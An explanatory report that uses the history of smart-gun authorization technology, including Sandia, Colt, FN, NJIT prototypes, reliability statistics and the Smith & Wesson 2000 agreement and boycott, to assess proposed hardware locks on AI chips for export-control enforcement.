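# Why Owner-Authorization Technologies Stall, and What That Means for Hardware-Enabled AI Chip Governance

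## Locks that decide who may use a device, and the proposals for AI chips

Owner-authorization technology is any feature that blocks the use of a device unless it recognizes an approved user, place or permission. Examples include phones that unlock with a fingerprint and cars that start only for a key with the right radio tag. A smart gun fires only after it recognizes an authorized user by fingerprint, face, radio token or similar means. *Owner-Authorized Handguns* (Davis and Pearson, 2003) summarized a workshop on whether such guns were feasible and how they might affect crime and accidents. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), a survey for the US Justice Department, found that the department had spent at least $12.6 million on the idea over fifteen years and that no smart gun was on commercial sale in the United States. Smart gun sales have been small since then.

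Researchers and policy analysts now propose similar locks for AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. Such a lock might let a government check which country an exported chip is in, or stop the chip from working for a buyer who broke the terms of sale. The smart gun's record can suggest what could go wrong, but it is an imperfect guide because a smart gun's lock serves the owner, which most of the proposed chip locks would not do.

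### The parts of a lock

Any authorization lock can be described by what it checks, who sets the rule, what happens when the check fails, and who bears the consequences of an error.

The National Academy of Engineering's 2005 assessment, *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns*, uses the standard division of identity checks into what a person knows (a PIN), has (a ring or card) or is (a fingerprint or a way of gripping). A PIN becomes less secure each time its owner shares it, a ring or card can be stolen, and a fingerprint can't be changed after someone copies it. In a gun, the part that checks the user must then control a part that blocks or frees the firing mechanism, such as a small motor or solenoid. AI chips sit in racks and serve many people at once, so the proposals mostly check where the chip is, whether it holds a current permission, or what work it is doing, rather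 than who is using it.

The rule about who may use a device can also be wrong, even when the sensor works perfectly. The National Academy of Engineering notes that a personalized weapon may be useless when a police officer is down and a colleague has to pick up the officer's gun. Unless someone enrolled the colleague beforehand, the lock will work as designed and keep the colleague from firing. A chip lock could fail in the same way if a data center lawfully resold its hardware and nobody updated the register.

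Designers also have to decide what a lock does when it fails, for example because its battery is flat, as distinct from when it works and rejects a stranger. The academy's committee said that a police weapon should fail armed, so that the officer can still shoot, but that a homeowner's weapon may fail disarmed, particularly if there are children in the house. Designers of chip locks face the same choice, but if a chip keeps running whenever it cannot complete its check, an owner can escape the rule by unplugging the network cable. A lock meant for enforcement therefore has to lean towards stopping the chip, which makes ordinary breakdowns more disruptive for honest users.

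Errors in a gun's lock harm people first, and then manufacturers. A gun maker that adds a lock may create a new liability for itself, and the academy's committee thought that settling this question could be a precondition for selling the weapons. The opposing argument, by analogy with air bags, is that makers who leave the lock out will face the lawsuits, but the committee saw several legal hurdles to such claims. The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, also warns in *"Authorized User Recognition" (a.k.a. "Smart Gun") Technology* (2021) that owners who trust the lock may leave loaded guns lying about.

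Gun owners have reason to worry both that a lock will wrongly block use and that it will wrongly allow it, but operators of AI chips mostly have reason to worry only about the first error. If a lock wrongly stops a chip, the operator loses computing time it has paid for. If a lock wrongly lets a smuggled chip run, the operator holding that chip loses nothing, and the harm falls on the government whose policy has failed and on those the policy was meant to protect.

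### False refusal and false acceptance

A false refusal occurs when the lock blocks someone entitled to use the device, and a false acceptance occurs when it lets in someone who is not. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, describes how the two errors are connected in a phone. At set-up, the phone stores a mathematical template of the owner's finger or face. At each later attempt, it makes a new template, scores its similarity to the stored one, and opens if the score is above a threshold.

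Write s for the score and t for the threshold. Then:

- false refusal rate = probability that s falls below t, given an entitled user
- false acceptance rate = probability that s reaches t, given anyone else

For a given sensor, raising t increases the first rate or leaves it unchanged, and lowers the second. Lowering t does the reverse. NIST notes the same trade-off in iris recognition. A better sensor, which further separates the scores of owners and strangers, can improve both rates at once.

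Where to put t depends on what each error costs. If q is the share of attempts that come from entitled users, the expected cost of an attempt is roughly

q × (false refusal rate) × (cost of a refusal) + (1 − q) × (false acceptance rate) × (cost of an acceptance).

A phone owner who is wrongly refused can type a passcode. NIST suggests that a good setting might admit a stranger once in 10,000 attempts and refuse the owner once in 100,000. For a handgun, the academy's committee wanted false refusals as close to zero as possible, recognition within a quarter of a second, and false acceptances at 5 percent or lower. It was prepared to let more strangers through because it put such weight on not refusing an officer. At a 5 percent rate, a child who pulled the trigger twenty times would have about a 64 percent chance of firing the gun at least once if each try were independent. The same child's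 tries are probably not independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher.

The number of wrongful shutdowns also depends on how often the check runs. If a chip lock wrongly failed once in 100,000 checks, a company that checked 100,000 chips daily would have one lawful chip stop each day, on average.

Some chip locks don't use a similarity score, because a digital signature on a permission is either valid or invalid. But choosing how long the permission lasts creates the same trade-off. A long permission lets a smuggled chip keep running for months, while a short one means that a brief failure at the office that issues renewals can stop machines whose owners have done nothing wrong. Location checks are more like fingerprint readers. They usually rely on how quickly a chip responds to a signal, and a slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, so someone must decide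 how much delay to allow.

These rates apply only when people present themselves honestly. Someone who uses a mold of the owner's finger is attempting what NIST calls a presentation attack, which evaluators measure separately. Error rates for ordinary strangers are therefore a poor guide to how well a lock will resist a determined attacker. The likely attacker also depends on whom the lock serves.

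### Whose rule the lock enforces

A smart gun protects its owner from other people, such as a thief, a child or a suspect who grabs an officer's weapon. The owner wants the lock to work, so they keep it charged and have little reason to break it. An operating licence on an AI chip enforces a seller's or a government's rule against the chip's owner. The owner then has the most reason to defeat the lock, and also has the chip, tools and as much time as they like.

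Most of the chip proposals are of this rule-enforcing kind, and they are fairly open about it. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, suggests operating licences for cases where an owner turns out to have acquired a chip in breach of export rules, or refuses a legally required verification. It defines the "adversary" as anyone trying to get around the mechanism, which may simply be a company evading regulations. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI development, goes further and proposes that new chips should function only if they securely prove their location.

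The distinction between locks that serve the owner and locks that restrict the owner is not always clear. An iPhone's security hardware helps deter theft, but it also prevents the owner from installing applications that Apple has not authorized. Google remotely checks that the chips in its own data centers have not been compromised. In that case the owner sets the rules, but the same circuitry could support a government's check on someone else's chips. In an intermediate case, owners restrict themselves so that others will trust them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a tamper-proof enclosure and an additional processor beside the AI chip, so that states and companies could make commitments about their computing that rivals could verify. An owner might accept such a lock if its rivals did too, but the lock would still have to hold against an owner who later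 changed its mind.

A law requiring everyone to buy smart guns would force the purchase, but the lock itself would still serve the owner. Many gun owners oppose such a law even though they have no objection to the device.

### AI chips and export controls

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units). Developers link thousands of them to train the largest models. Firmware is low-level software, stored on a device, that controls how the hardware starts and runs. A lock in firmware is cheaper to add than one in silicon because the manufacturer can send it as an update. However, an attacker who can replace the firmware can remove the lock.

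Attestation is a cryptographic proof that shows a remote party which chip it is dealing with and what software that chip runs. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and the remote party checks the signature. The proof is reliable only if the key stays secret. CNAS's 2024 working paper *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* points out that Nvidia's chips already have features of this sort, but that these features cannot withstand attackers who have physical access to the hardware.

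Export controls are laws that require a seller to get government permission before sending certain goods to certain countries or buyers. That permission, called an export licence, allows a chip to be shipped, whereas an operating licence allows it to run. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, has controlled advanced AI chips since October 2022, with China as the main target. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips bound for China and Macau, but in November the bureau tightened other parts of the system with a new rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the bureau added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil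 and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion. Diversion means moving an exported product to a buyer or country for which it was not licensed.

Advocates propose chip locks because export controls are hard to enforce after a chip is sold. CNAS wrote in 2024 that officials had no reliable way of knowing who held a chip once it had left the country. Setting up a shell company took hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while exposing one could take investigators years. Chips were already being smuggled, and because officials could not tell good buyers from bad ones, the controls covered everybody.

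The November rule also covers data centers abroad that provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop firms from getting around the restrictions by renting chips remotely. Remote rental limits what a location-based lock can do, because a chip can be where its export licence says it should be while working for a customer on another continent.

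### Three proposals

Hardware-enabled mechanisms are functions in a chip or its firmware that report on or restrict how the chip is used. Three of them are discussed most often.

An operating licence is a signed permission that must be renewed periodically, or the chip stops or slows down. The manufacturer or a regulator would issue the renewals. Such a licence need not amount to a kill switch, which lets someone other than the owner disable a device remotely. CNAS says it does not advocate at-will shutdown. However, an owner whose renewal never arrives may see little difference between the two.

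Location verification checks where a chip is, usually by timing its response to a signal from a server at a known place. It can show that a chip is not in China without revealing its exact location. In the milder versions, a failed check only produces a report.

A usage lock limits what a device may be used for, rather than who may use it. CNAS describes one that would restrict fast communication to a set number of chips, so a buyer could run ordinary workloads but not assemble a cluster large enough to train a frontier model.

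| Lock | What it checks | Who sets the rule | When the check fails | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart gun | Fingerprint, face or token | Owner or police force | Gun does not fire | User, if refused; user or bystander, if a stranger can fire |
| Operating licence | A current signed permission | Manufacturer or regulator | Chip slows or stops | Operator, if refused; government, if a diverted chip runs |
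| Location verification | Distance from known servers | Exporter or government | A report, or a stop in strict versions | Operator, if wrongly suspected; government, if misled |
| Usage lock | Type or scale of work | Manufacturer or government | Restricted function stays off | Operator, if lawful work is blocked; government, if banned work gets through |

The three can be combined. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that a regulator could make licence renewal depend on the chip's location, reports of its activity or its compliance with usage limits. Some of the three are closer to working than others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) grades 20 mechanisms by feasibility and finds that most of the more feasible ones monitor chips or support administrative enforcement. Software-based location checks could be ready soon, but licences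 enforced by the hardware itself still need research and development.

### Three obstacles

Smart guns ran into trouble over reliability, over demand and over compulsion, and each of these has a likely counterpart in chips.

Disputes about reliability are partly about how often a lock errs and partly about how much error people should have to tolerate. Police officers surveyed in the 1990s ranked reliability as their top concern about smart guns, although there was essentially no such gun to test at the time. With chip locks, operators will ask how often the lock stops lawful work, and governments will ask whether it withstands attacks by the chip's owner. These are separate disputes, since a design can do well on one count and badly on the other.

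Market resistance occurs when buyers do not want the feature or sellers do not want to be seen offering it. Greene reports that one firm, iGun Technology, had parts for about 50 smart shotguns in 1998 and shelved the project when its market research found little demand. A rule-enforcing lock is harder to sell, since it offers the buyer little except a restriction. CNAS therefore proposes using market access as an incentive, with the Commerce Department looking more favorably on exports of chips that carry the mechanisms. If that worked, the lock would come with a chip the buyer could not otherwise have had, which would be much easier to sell.

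Backlash against a mandate can damage a technology even among people who do not object to the technology itself. NSSF says it does not oppose developing smart guns but opposes any requirement to use them. Foreign chip buyers cannot vote on an American mandate, but they can look for other suppliers. CNAS already sees that risk in broad export controls, and presents chip locks as a way to reduce it by allowing narrower controls. This depends on buyers finding a lock that someone else controls less burdensome than broad export controls, and some may well prefer a slower chip that nobody else controls.

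## The dispute over whether smart guns fire when needed

American smart gun research began as a response to police officers being shot with their own weapons. According to FBI figures cited by Greene, attackers killed 182 officers between 1979 and 1992 with a service gun taken from the victim or a colleague, about 16 percent of all officers killed. In 1994 Sandia National Laboratories, a US government engineering laboratory, began looking for a technical remedy with funding from the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency. Over the next two decades, companies and universities built a series of prototypes, but none published enough test data to settle whether such a gun would fire when its owner needed it.

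### What police officers asked for

Sandia National Laboratories' *Smart Gun Technology project. Final report* (1996) describes a project to find out what officers wanted, rank the technologies that might provide it, and demonstrate the best ones in models. More than 300 people in law enforcement completed the project's questionnaire, which asked them to name, in their own words, their two main concerns about a smart gun and two ways it could cause them problems. Concerns about reliability came up almost three times as often as any other kind.

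Sandia turned the answers into engineering requirements, which *"Smart Gun" Technology Update* (Wirsbinski, 2001) reprinted. The lock had to work in either hand and through leather gloves, last for 10,000 live rounds, hold out for more than a minute against someone who had just taken the gun, and add less than $60 to the price. The false refusal rate was supposed to be 0 percent, but a separate requirement allowed the mechanism to fail once in 1,000 times after correctly identifying the user. Either failure could leave an officer unable to fire, so the requirements were slightly less strict than a 0 percent failure rate.

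The laboratory's demonstration models covered 14 technologies. They were pistol attachments that showed how a fingerprint reader, a voice recognizer or a radio tag might work, and were far from being guns that could undergo firing trials. The official abstract (National Institute of Justice, 1996) called the officers' requirements "very idealistic" and concluded that no perfect smart gun technology existed. Radio tags scored highest, but *Smart Cops Saying 'No'*, an article arguing against smart gun mandates, points out that no technology earned a grade above "B" because of reliability problems.

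### Colt, FN and the radio token

Colt's Manufacturing Company had already spent $1 million of its own money on a smart pistol when the NIJ gave it about $500,000 in 1997 to build a better one. When the user gripped the pistol, a switch in the handle made the pistol send a signal to the user's wristband, which returned a code. If the code matched one stored in the pistol, a small motor pulled a blocking bar out of the trigger's path. The first version communicated by radio and the second by a fluctuating magnetic field, which is harder to interfere with.

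Colt built two pistols of the second type. They took half a second to recognize the user, twice as long as intended. Colt had not hardened some of the load-bearing parts, and test firing damaged both guns, one of them beyond repair. They were too fragile for reliability tests, so there is no failure rate for Colt's gun. The NIJ had planned to buy 20 more for trials at two police academies, but Colt never made them. Colt stopped work in 2000, which Wirsbinski attributed to technical difficulties and lack of funding.

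FN Manufacturing, the American subsidiary of a Belgian gun maker, got further with $2.6 million from the NIJ. Its pistol checked for a radio tag in a ring on the user's finger. The company fired 1,500 rounds from three prototypes and ran 150 recognition checks without an error. Its goal was to recognize the owner at least 99.95 percent of the time. But after 600 rounds, one pistol began firing for an unauthorized tester because a loose screw had lodged in the mechanism. A hard blow to the side of the gun could also override the lock. Recognition took more than 0.6 seconds, and the gun behaved erratically if the user moved too quickly. FN concluded that the system needed more engineering and testing, and the project ended when no further funding came.

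Inventors also designed guns that would fire only in a permitted place, such as the owner's home, but nobody has commercialized one.

### Grip recognition in New Jersey

The New Jersey Institute of Technology (NJIT) sought to build a gun that needed no ring or wristband. Pressure sensors in the pistol's grip recorded the hand's squeeze during the first half-second of a trigger pull, and software compared the pattern with those of enrolled users. In American City & County's *Smart Gun Can Stay Muzzled*, the project's leader gave an early reliability figure of 90 percent. Five campus police officers had trained with the test gun by then. NJIT later reported that, in a small pool of subjects, the system recognized authorized users about 97 percent of the time and rejected others about 98 percent of the time. At that rate, the gun would fail to recognize its owner about 300 times in 10,000 draws.

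NJIT's first three integrated prototypes could fire only one shot and had no working lock, just a light that showed whether the gun would have accepted the user. A later version with a lock fired more than 750 rounds of training ammunition without trouble, though it drained a nine-volt battery in about ten rounds until the engineers replaced its solenoid with a shape-memory alloy spring. That mainly tested the machinery, not whether the software would recognize a frightened or injured person. Wirsbinski had warned in 2001 that nobody knew how much stress, injury or thin gloves would alter a grip. In 2013, Greene still thought the method needed independent research on a more representative group of people.

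### How much testing would be enough

A false refusal rate of 1 percent means 100 failures in 10,000 draws, and a rate of 0.1 percent means 10. It takes a lot of testing to show that a gun has reached the lower rate. Suppose the gun refuses its owner with probability p on each draw, and that each draw is independent of the others. The chance of n draws in a row without a refusal is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below p, a tester needs enough clean draws to bring that chance down to 5 percent:

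(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p

| False refusal rate to rule out | Failures in 10,000 draws | Trials needed with no failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | about 6,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | about 30,000 |

FN's 150 clean checks were therefore weak evidence of reliability. They are compatible with a false refusal rate of up to about 2 percent, and a gun that refused its owner in 1 percent of draws would have had a 22 percent chance of passing the test. To show that it had met its goal of 99.95 percent, FN would have needed 40 times as many clean checks. A maker needs about 3,000 trials without a refusal to claim a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 4,700 if there is one refusal.

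Even these figures are probably too low, because real draws are not independent. A fingerprint reader that fails on a wet finger will tend to fail again on the next try, and 30,000 draws by one engineer with dry hands would show little about how reliably the gun works for anyone else. To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for each condition, such as gloves, rain or the weaker hand, a maker would need about 3,000 trials per condition without a failure.

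Chip makers could collect this kind of evidence more easily. An operator that checked 10,000 chips once a day would have 30,000 trials in three days, although a single network fault could affect all the chips at once.

### What the 2013 review found

Greene's review for the NIJ looked at the work of 13 developers and judged that three of them, Armatix, Kodiak Industries and iGun Technology, had designs that were at least close to production. It also found that nobody had ever published data demonstrating the overall reliability of a smart gun. (Biofire, a newer maker, has since reported test results for its own pistol.)

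The review included no physical testing, so its failure rates came from the companies. Kodiak, a Utah firm with a fingerprint lock for pistols, expected fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 but was still planning its tests. It would have needed about 30,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate. iGun had better evidence for the shotgun it developed in 1998. The gun passed a 3,000-round endurance test, its switch still worked after 13,000 clicks, and the only failure came when mud jammed the ordinary parts of the gun. This is good evidence that electronics can survive recoil, which had been in serious doubt after Colt's experience, but weaker evidence that the gun would reliably recognize an authorized user, since clicking a switch on a test bench is much easier than grabbing a gun in the dark.

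The trade association NSSF complained in *U.S. Justice Dept. Agrees* (2013) that the review had relied on company marketing materials. That is a little unfair, because the review team visited several developers and fired both the iGun shotgun and the Armatix pistol. But the team fired only ten rounds from the Armatix, so the complaint has some merit regarding failure rates.

### The case against the lock, and the reply

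The basic objection to a smart gun is that the lock adds a new way for the gun to fail in an emergency. If an ordinary pistol fails with probability g, and its lock independently refuses the owner with probability r, the chance that the gun does not fire is

1 − (1 − g)(1 − r) ≈ g + r

Fitting a lock that fails once in 1,000 times to a pistol that fails once in 2,000 would make the gun three times as likely to fail. Sandia's first requirement was that the lock must not make a gun significantly less reliable than existing firearms, and by that measure even quite a good lock does badly. Kodiak said its lock would fail less often than the pistol it was mounted on. That may well be true, but the lock's failures would still add to the pistol's.

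Supporters of the technology reply that ordinary guns fail too, and people tolerate it. California's firing test for handguns, for example, allows up to six malfunctions in 600 rounds, or 1 percent. The comparison is inexact because a trained shooter can clear many ordinary jams within a few seconds, while someone whose gun does not recognize them may not know what to fix. Still, it shows that ordinary guns are not held to a standard of zero failures.

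They also argue that unauthorized use kills people. The National Academy of Engineering counted 616 officers killed in the line of duty between 1994 and 2003, 50 of them with their own weapons. It also noted that firearm accidents killed 72 children aged 14 or younger in 2001. A lock would not have saved all of them, and the academy cited a literature review that found too little data to predict how smart guns would affect deaths and injuries.

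Suppose, for illustration, that American police officers had to fire to save a life 1,000 times a year. With a 1 percent false refusal rate, an officer's gun would fail to fire in ten of those cases, and with a 0.1 percent rate, in one. About five officers a year are killed with their own guns, and a working lock might save most of them. Not every refusal would be fatal, so the number of refusals can't be compared directly with the number of lives saved. Still, on these assumptions, a lock with a 0.1 percent rate looks worthwhile, while one with a 1 percent rate might lead to more officers' deaths than it prevented. The published tests were too small to show which of these rates the prototypes had reached.

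The benefit to police was also shrinking. The academy reported that the number of officers killed each year with their own weapons had fallen from about 15 in the 1980s to about five. An NIJ official attributed the drop partly to holsters that make a gun harder to snatch, body armor, better trauma care and training in how to resist a gun grab, none of which makes an officer's gun depend on electronics.

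Most homeowners, by contrast, rarely need to fire in self-defense, but a child may be in the house every day. The academy thought that a home gun designed mainly to reject children could use a less demanding sensor, although it would still have to recognize an owner under stress.

### A written standard in 2016

Developers had no agreed test for smart guns. Kodiak was writing its own, and another firm, Safe Gun Technology, had borrowed its methods from the rules for medical devices. To fix this, the Obama administration proposed in April 2016 that police agencies set out the conditions under which they would consider buying smart guns, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. The NIJ published a draft in July. Route Fifty's *Justice eyes smart gun tech to secure officers' firearms* (2016) reports that the NIJ also ran a smart gun challenge in Maryland that summer.

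The final version, the National Institute of Justice's *Baseline Specifications for Law Enforcement Service Pistols with Security Technology* (2016), allows no more than 1 malfunction in 2,000 rounds. Testers fire 10,000 rounds from each of six pistols, so the limit is 30 malfunctions in 60,000 rounds. Of those rounds, 6,000 are single shots, each fired after drawing the pistol from the holster. Further tests cover heat, cold, dust, salt water, drops and radio interference.

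The 6,000 draws are the most relevant part of the test for a smart gun, because the lock must recognize its user again on each one. If the lock passed all of them, the tester could be 95 percent confident that its false refusal rate was below 1 in 2,000, at least for people like the test shooters. But the standard limits only total failures and sets no separate limit for the draws. A pistol could refuse its user on 30 of the 6,000 draws, or 1 in 200, and still meet the limit if it never failed otherwise, though it might break a separate rule that the lock must not inhibit the operator from firing.

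The specifications also require the lock to fail armed, as the academy's committee had wanted for police weapons, but this does not prevent a working lock from wrongly refusing an authorized user. Another rule requires a lock that is vulnerable to interference to let the operator fire if it detects an attempt to block the authorization signal. This protects an officer from a criminal with a jammer, but a criminal who has taken the officer's gun could also use a jammer to fire it. Resistance to attack therefore matters as well as reliability. A hacker defeated the lock on the Armatix pistol, for example.

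### Why nobody went first

The research programs produced very few guns. Colt built two of its second prototype, FN built four, and Smith & Wesson, which had proposed 50 for testing, delivered two. No one could run tens of thousands of trials on a couple of fragile, handmade pistols, and any significant change to the design would have meant starting the trials over.

Money was the main obstacle to showing that smart guns were reliable. The National Academy of Engineering estimated in 2005 that bringing one smart gun to market could cost about $30 million and take 5 to 10 years, compared with $3 million to $4 million to develop an ordinary gun. Gun companies lacked the necessary skills in electronics and sensors. They had spent very little of their own money on smart guns, and the academy expected development to stop when federal funding ran out. A small company would have had to pay for most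 of the engineering and testing, without sales revenue, before it could show buyers a convincing failure rate.

A large police order could have solved this problem, but the 2016 specifications did not include one. They state that they are not a procurement action and that meeting them does not oblige the government to award a contract. No agency would want to commit to buying a gun that did not yet exist, but without that commitment, manufacturers had to pay for a demanding test with no guarantee of a sale.

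Police forces had their own reasons to wait. Sandia had said that any smart gun must go through field trials, so some officers would have to carry one before anybody knew how reliable it was. In 2016 James Pasco, executive director of the Fraternal Order of Police, objected to officers being used as guinea pigs. Police Magazine supported the aim of preventing people from grabbing officers' guns but said the administration was trying to give officers smart guns long before they were ready. In 2017 an official at the federal firearms bureau, quoted in NSSF's *Factsheet Smart Gun*, said he did not think the technology was ready.

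Not everyone shared this reluctance. San Francisco's police chief, Greg Suhr, thought some of his officers would volunteer for a pilot. Richard Beary, president of the International Association of Chiefs of Police, said plenty of agencies would be interested in testing the guns, but he also said they had to work 100 percent of the time, which testing cannot prove.

When states began considering smart-gun mandates, nearly all the bills exempted the police. *Smart Cops Saying 'No'* claims sponsors added the exemptions because officers would otherwise have come to the state capitols in large numbers to testify against the bills. Wirsbinski said police were exempted because no available smart gun met their requirements. Whichever explanation is right, the exemptions made it much harder to persuade civilians that smart guns were ready for them to use.

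## Smith & Wesson's 2000 agreement and the boycott that followed

Colt's managers ran into trouble over smart guns well before their prototype was ready for testing. Donald Zilkha, an investor who had bought Colt out of bankruptcy, hired former car executive Ronald Stewart to run it. They hoped a smart pistol would get Colt into the police market and appeal to parents who were afraid to keep a gun at home. Other gun makers objected that the electronics would add hundreds of dollars to the price of a $400 to $600 pistol, and that a dead battery or a jolted wire could disable it. They also feared that legislators would eventually ban guns that weren't smart. In late 1997, Stewart wrote a trade magazine editorial that backed smart gun research but also proposed a federal permit for gun owners. Many gun owners boycotted Colt, and Zilkha replaced Stewart the following year. Because the editorial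 took both positions, it is hard to tell how much of the anger was about the smart gun.

Smith & Wesson was the largest American handgun maker when it signed an agreement with the Clinton administration on March 17, 2000, that included a promise to develop smart guns. A boycott followed, and fourteen months after the agreement its owner sold the company for $15 million. Smart guns were a small part of the agreement, and most of the company's critics were angrier about the rest, so the boycott and sale are not clear evidence that the market rejected smart guns.

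### What the company promised

By early 2000 Smith & Wesson faced more than 30 lawsuits, many from cities that wanted gun makers to pay the costs of gun violence. Andrew Cuomo, the federal housing secretary, was threatening another on behalf of the country's public housing authorities. *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history by Smoking Gun, an advocacy group critical of the gun industry, describes secret meetings at airports between federal officials and Ed Shultz, the company's chief executive. An executive from Glock, a rival gun maker, joined the talks for a few weeks, but he did not share Shultz's belief that smart guns were feasible, and Glock withdrew.

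The agreement committed Smith & Wesson to spend 2 percent of its annual firearms revenue on developing smart gun technology. Within 36 months, the company had to build this technology into all new designs except collectors' guns. It could keep selling its existing designs without the technology, unless the eight companies with the largest US sales all agreed to put it in every gun. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm (NRA-ILA) published the full text as *Settlement Document* (2000).

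Smith & Wesson's sales were about $112 million in the year to April 2000, so 2 percent came to at most $2.2 million a year, or $6.7 million by the deadline. That was far less than the cost of bringing one smart gun to market, which the National Academy of Engineering later put at about $30 million. The company would have had to find the rest elsewhere or avoid introducing new designs.

The dealer rules would have affected gun shops much sooner. Smith & Wesson could sell only through dealers who accepted a code of conduct. The code required dealers to carry at least $1 million in liability insurance where it was available, open their records to inspectors, and stay away from gun shows unless every sale there involved a background check. Customers had to pass a safety course or exam before buying a gun, and anyone buying two handguns had to wait 14 days to collect the second. Dealers also had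 to stop selling semi-automatic assault weapons and magazines holding more than ten rounds, including older magazines that were still legal.

The agreement left unclear whether its rules for dealers covered every gun in a shop or only Smith & Wessons. The inventory-tracking rule expressly applied only to Smith & Wesson's products. Other rules had no such limit, and one required dealers to sell only firearms that met the agreement's design criteria. Read literally, this would have stopped a shop that stocked Smith & Wessons from selling many of its rivals' guns. A week after the signing, Barrett (2000) reported in the Wall Street Journal that dealers were unsure which reading was right and that many might drop the brand if the rules covered every gun. In April, after the boycott had begun, the company clarified that the rules covered only its own products, according to *Smith & Wesson “Clarification”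 of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* by the Violence Policy Center, a gun-control group that called the settlement a sham.

In return, the governments that signed dropped their lawsuits permanently and promised not to file equivalent ones. In a press release, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD (2000)) listed 15 local governments that had approved the deal, out of about 30 with suits pending. The NRA said the deal ended only a third of the municipal suits. The protection had some value, because New York State left Smith & Wesson out when it sued nine gun makers that June. But the company's 2001 accounts show it was still defending itself against other cities.

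### The boycott and the fall in sales

Gun Owners of America, a gun-rights group, called for a boycott on March 21, four days after the signing. Gun Tests' *Boycott Smith & Wesson?*, which gives this date, says its editor had received nearly 100 messages about the deal, all hostile. Accounts differ on whether the NRA started the boycott. Smoking Gun says it did, but *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, a 2018 Washington Post article, says other groups called for it. The NRA certainly helped. Its president, Charlton Heston, appeared in television ads accusing the company's British owner, Tomkins, of trying to bring back colonial rule.

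Rival companies encouraged dealers to join the boycott. Ryan Busse, then a salesman for the gun maker Kimber, spent a day calling and faxing shops and later wrote that he had persuaded at least 50 major dealers to drop Smith & Wesson, according to The Trace (2021). The attorneys general of New York and Connecticut accused Kimber and other gun companies of colluding to punish Smith & Wesson, but dropped their antitrust suit a year later. Some dealers needed little persuasion. "Smith & Wesson," a column in the shooting magazine *Handloader*, said they resented a British-owned company telling them how to run their businesses.

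The best evidence of the damage is in the audited accounts that Smith & Wesson's buyer, Saf-T-Hammer (2001), filed with the US securities regulator. The US sales figures below are total sales minus sales abroad.

| | Year to April 29, 2000 | Year to April 28, 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales | $112.0 million | $70.7 million | −37% |
| US sales | $95.5 million | $55.6 million | −42% |
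| Sales abroad | $16.4 million | $15.1 million | −8% |
| Research and development | $1.6 million | $1.6 million | +3% |
| Net loss | $0.2 million | $57.6 million | |

The first year includes about six weeks after the signing, so the comparison may slightly understate the fall. But $29 million of the second year's loss was a goodwill write-down, an accounting charge rather than money spent.

The much smaller fall abroad suggests that the cause was in the United States, but it was not necessarily the boycott, because American handgun sales were falling generally. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* quoted the owner of a large Georgia gun shop whose sales had dropped by about 20 percent in a year. One shop's sales can't establish how far the whole US market fell, but if it fell by the same percentage, the slump would account for about $19 million of Smith & Wesson's lost US sales.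 The boycott probably explains much of the remaining $21 million or so.

Shultz admitted in June that the boycott was hurting the company and had contributed to his decision to halt nearly all production at two plants during July. Miller (2000) reported in *Smith & Wesson President Admits Consumer Anger Hurting Sales* that the halt was expected to mean layoffs for up to 400 of the plants' 800 workers. In October the company announced it was laying off about 125 people, or 15 percent of its workforce, and blamed the boycott and slumping sales. By then, Deseret News (2000) reported, Sturm, Ruger had overtaken it as the largest handgun maker and Shultz had lost his job.

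In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona maker of gun locks. The price was $15 million, compared with the $112.5 million Tomkins had paid in 1987, according to HeraldNet's *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. The boycott can't account for the whole difference. In 1997 Tomkins had taken a $73.8 million dividend from Smith & Wesson in the form of a loan note, which left the company heavily in debt to its owner. Saf-T-Hammer also took on the risk of the remaining lawsuits, and a London analyst said the price allowed for this. Tomkins had other reasons to sell, since it was shedding businesses to concentrate on engineering, according to its announcement in The Auto Channel's *Tomkins Disposes of Smith & Wesson* (2001). After settling loans between the two companies and leaving Smith & Wesson with some cash, Tomkins expected to pay out about £23 million more than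 it received.

### Why government buyers did not make up the loss

The administration tried to reward Smith & Wesson with police business. The day after the signing, Cuomo said he would direct 3,200 public housing authorities to favor companies that adopted the new standards. He then organized a coalition of local governments to favor those companies when buying police guns. The coalition grew from 29 cities and counties in March to more than 400 state and local governments by June. Cuomo estimated that governments bought more than 500,000 guns a year, about a quarter of the handgun market.

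Members of the coalition had promised very little. Under HUD's *The Pledge*, they would support making a gun maker's conduct "a consideration" in their purchases, and only when comparing similar guns at similar prices. A Wall Street Journal report from April 2000 found several reasons to doubt that many orders would follow:

- Most places would have had to amend laws that required them to buy on price and quality.
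- Many police forces had recently bought guns. Philadelphia had just finished buying Glocks for its 7,000 officers.
- Some officers chose their own guns. Miami-Dade considered a $100 rebate for those who picked a Smith & Wesson, but it would probably have tempted only the 100 or so recruits who bought guns each year.
- New guns were expensive. St. Louis could refurbish its 1,800 pistols for $75,000, while replacing them would cost at least $500,000.

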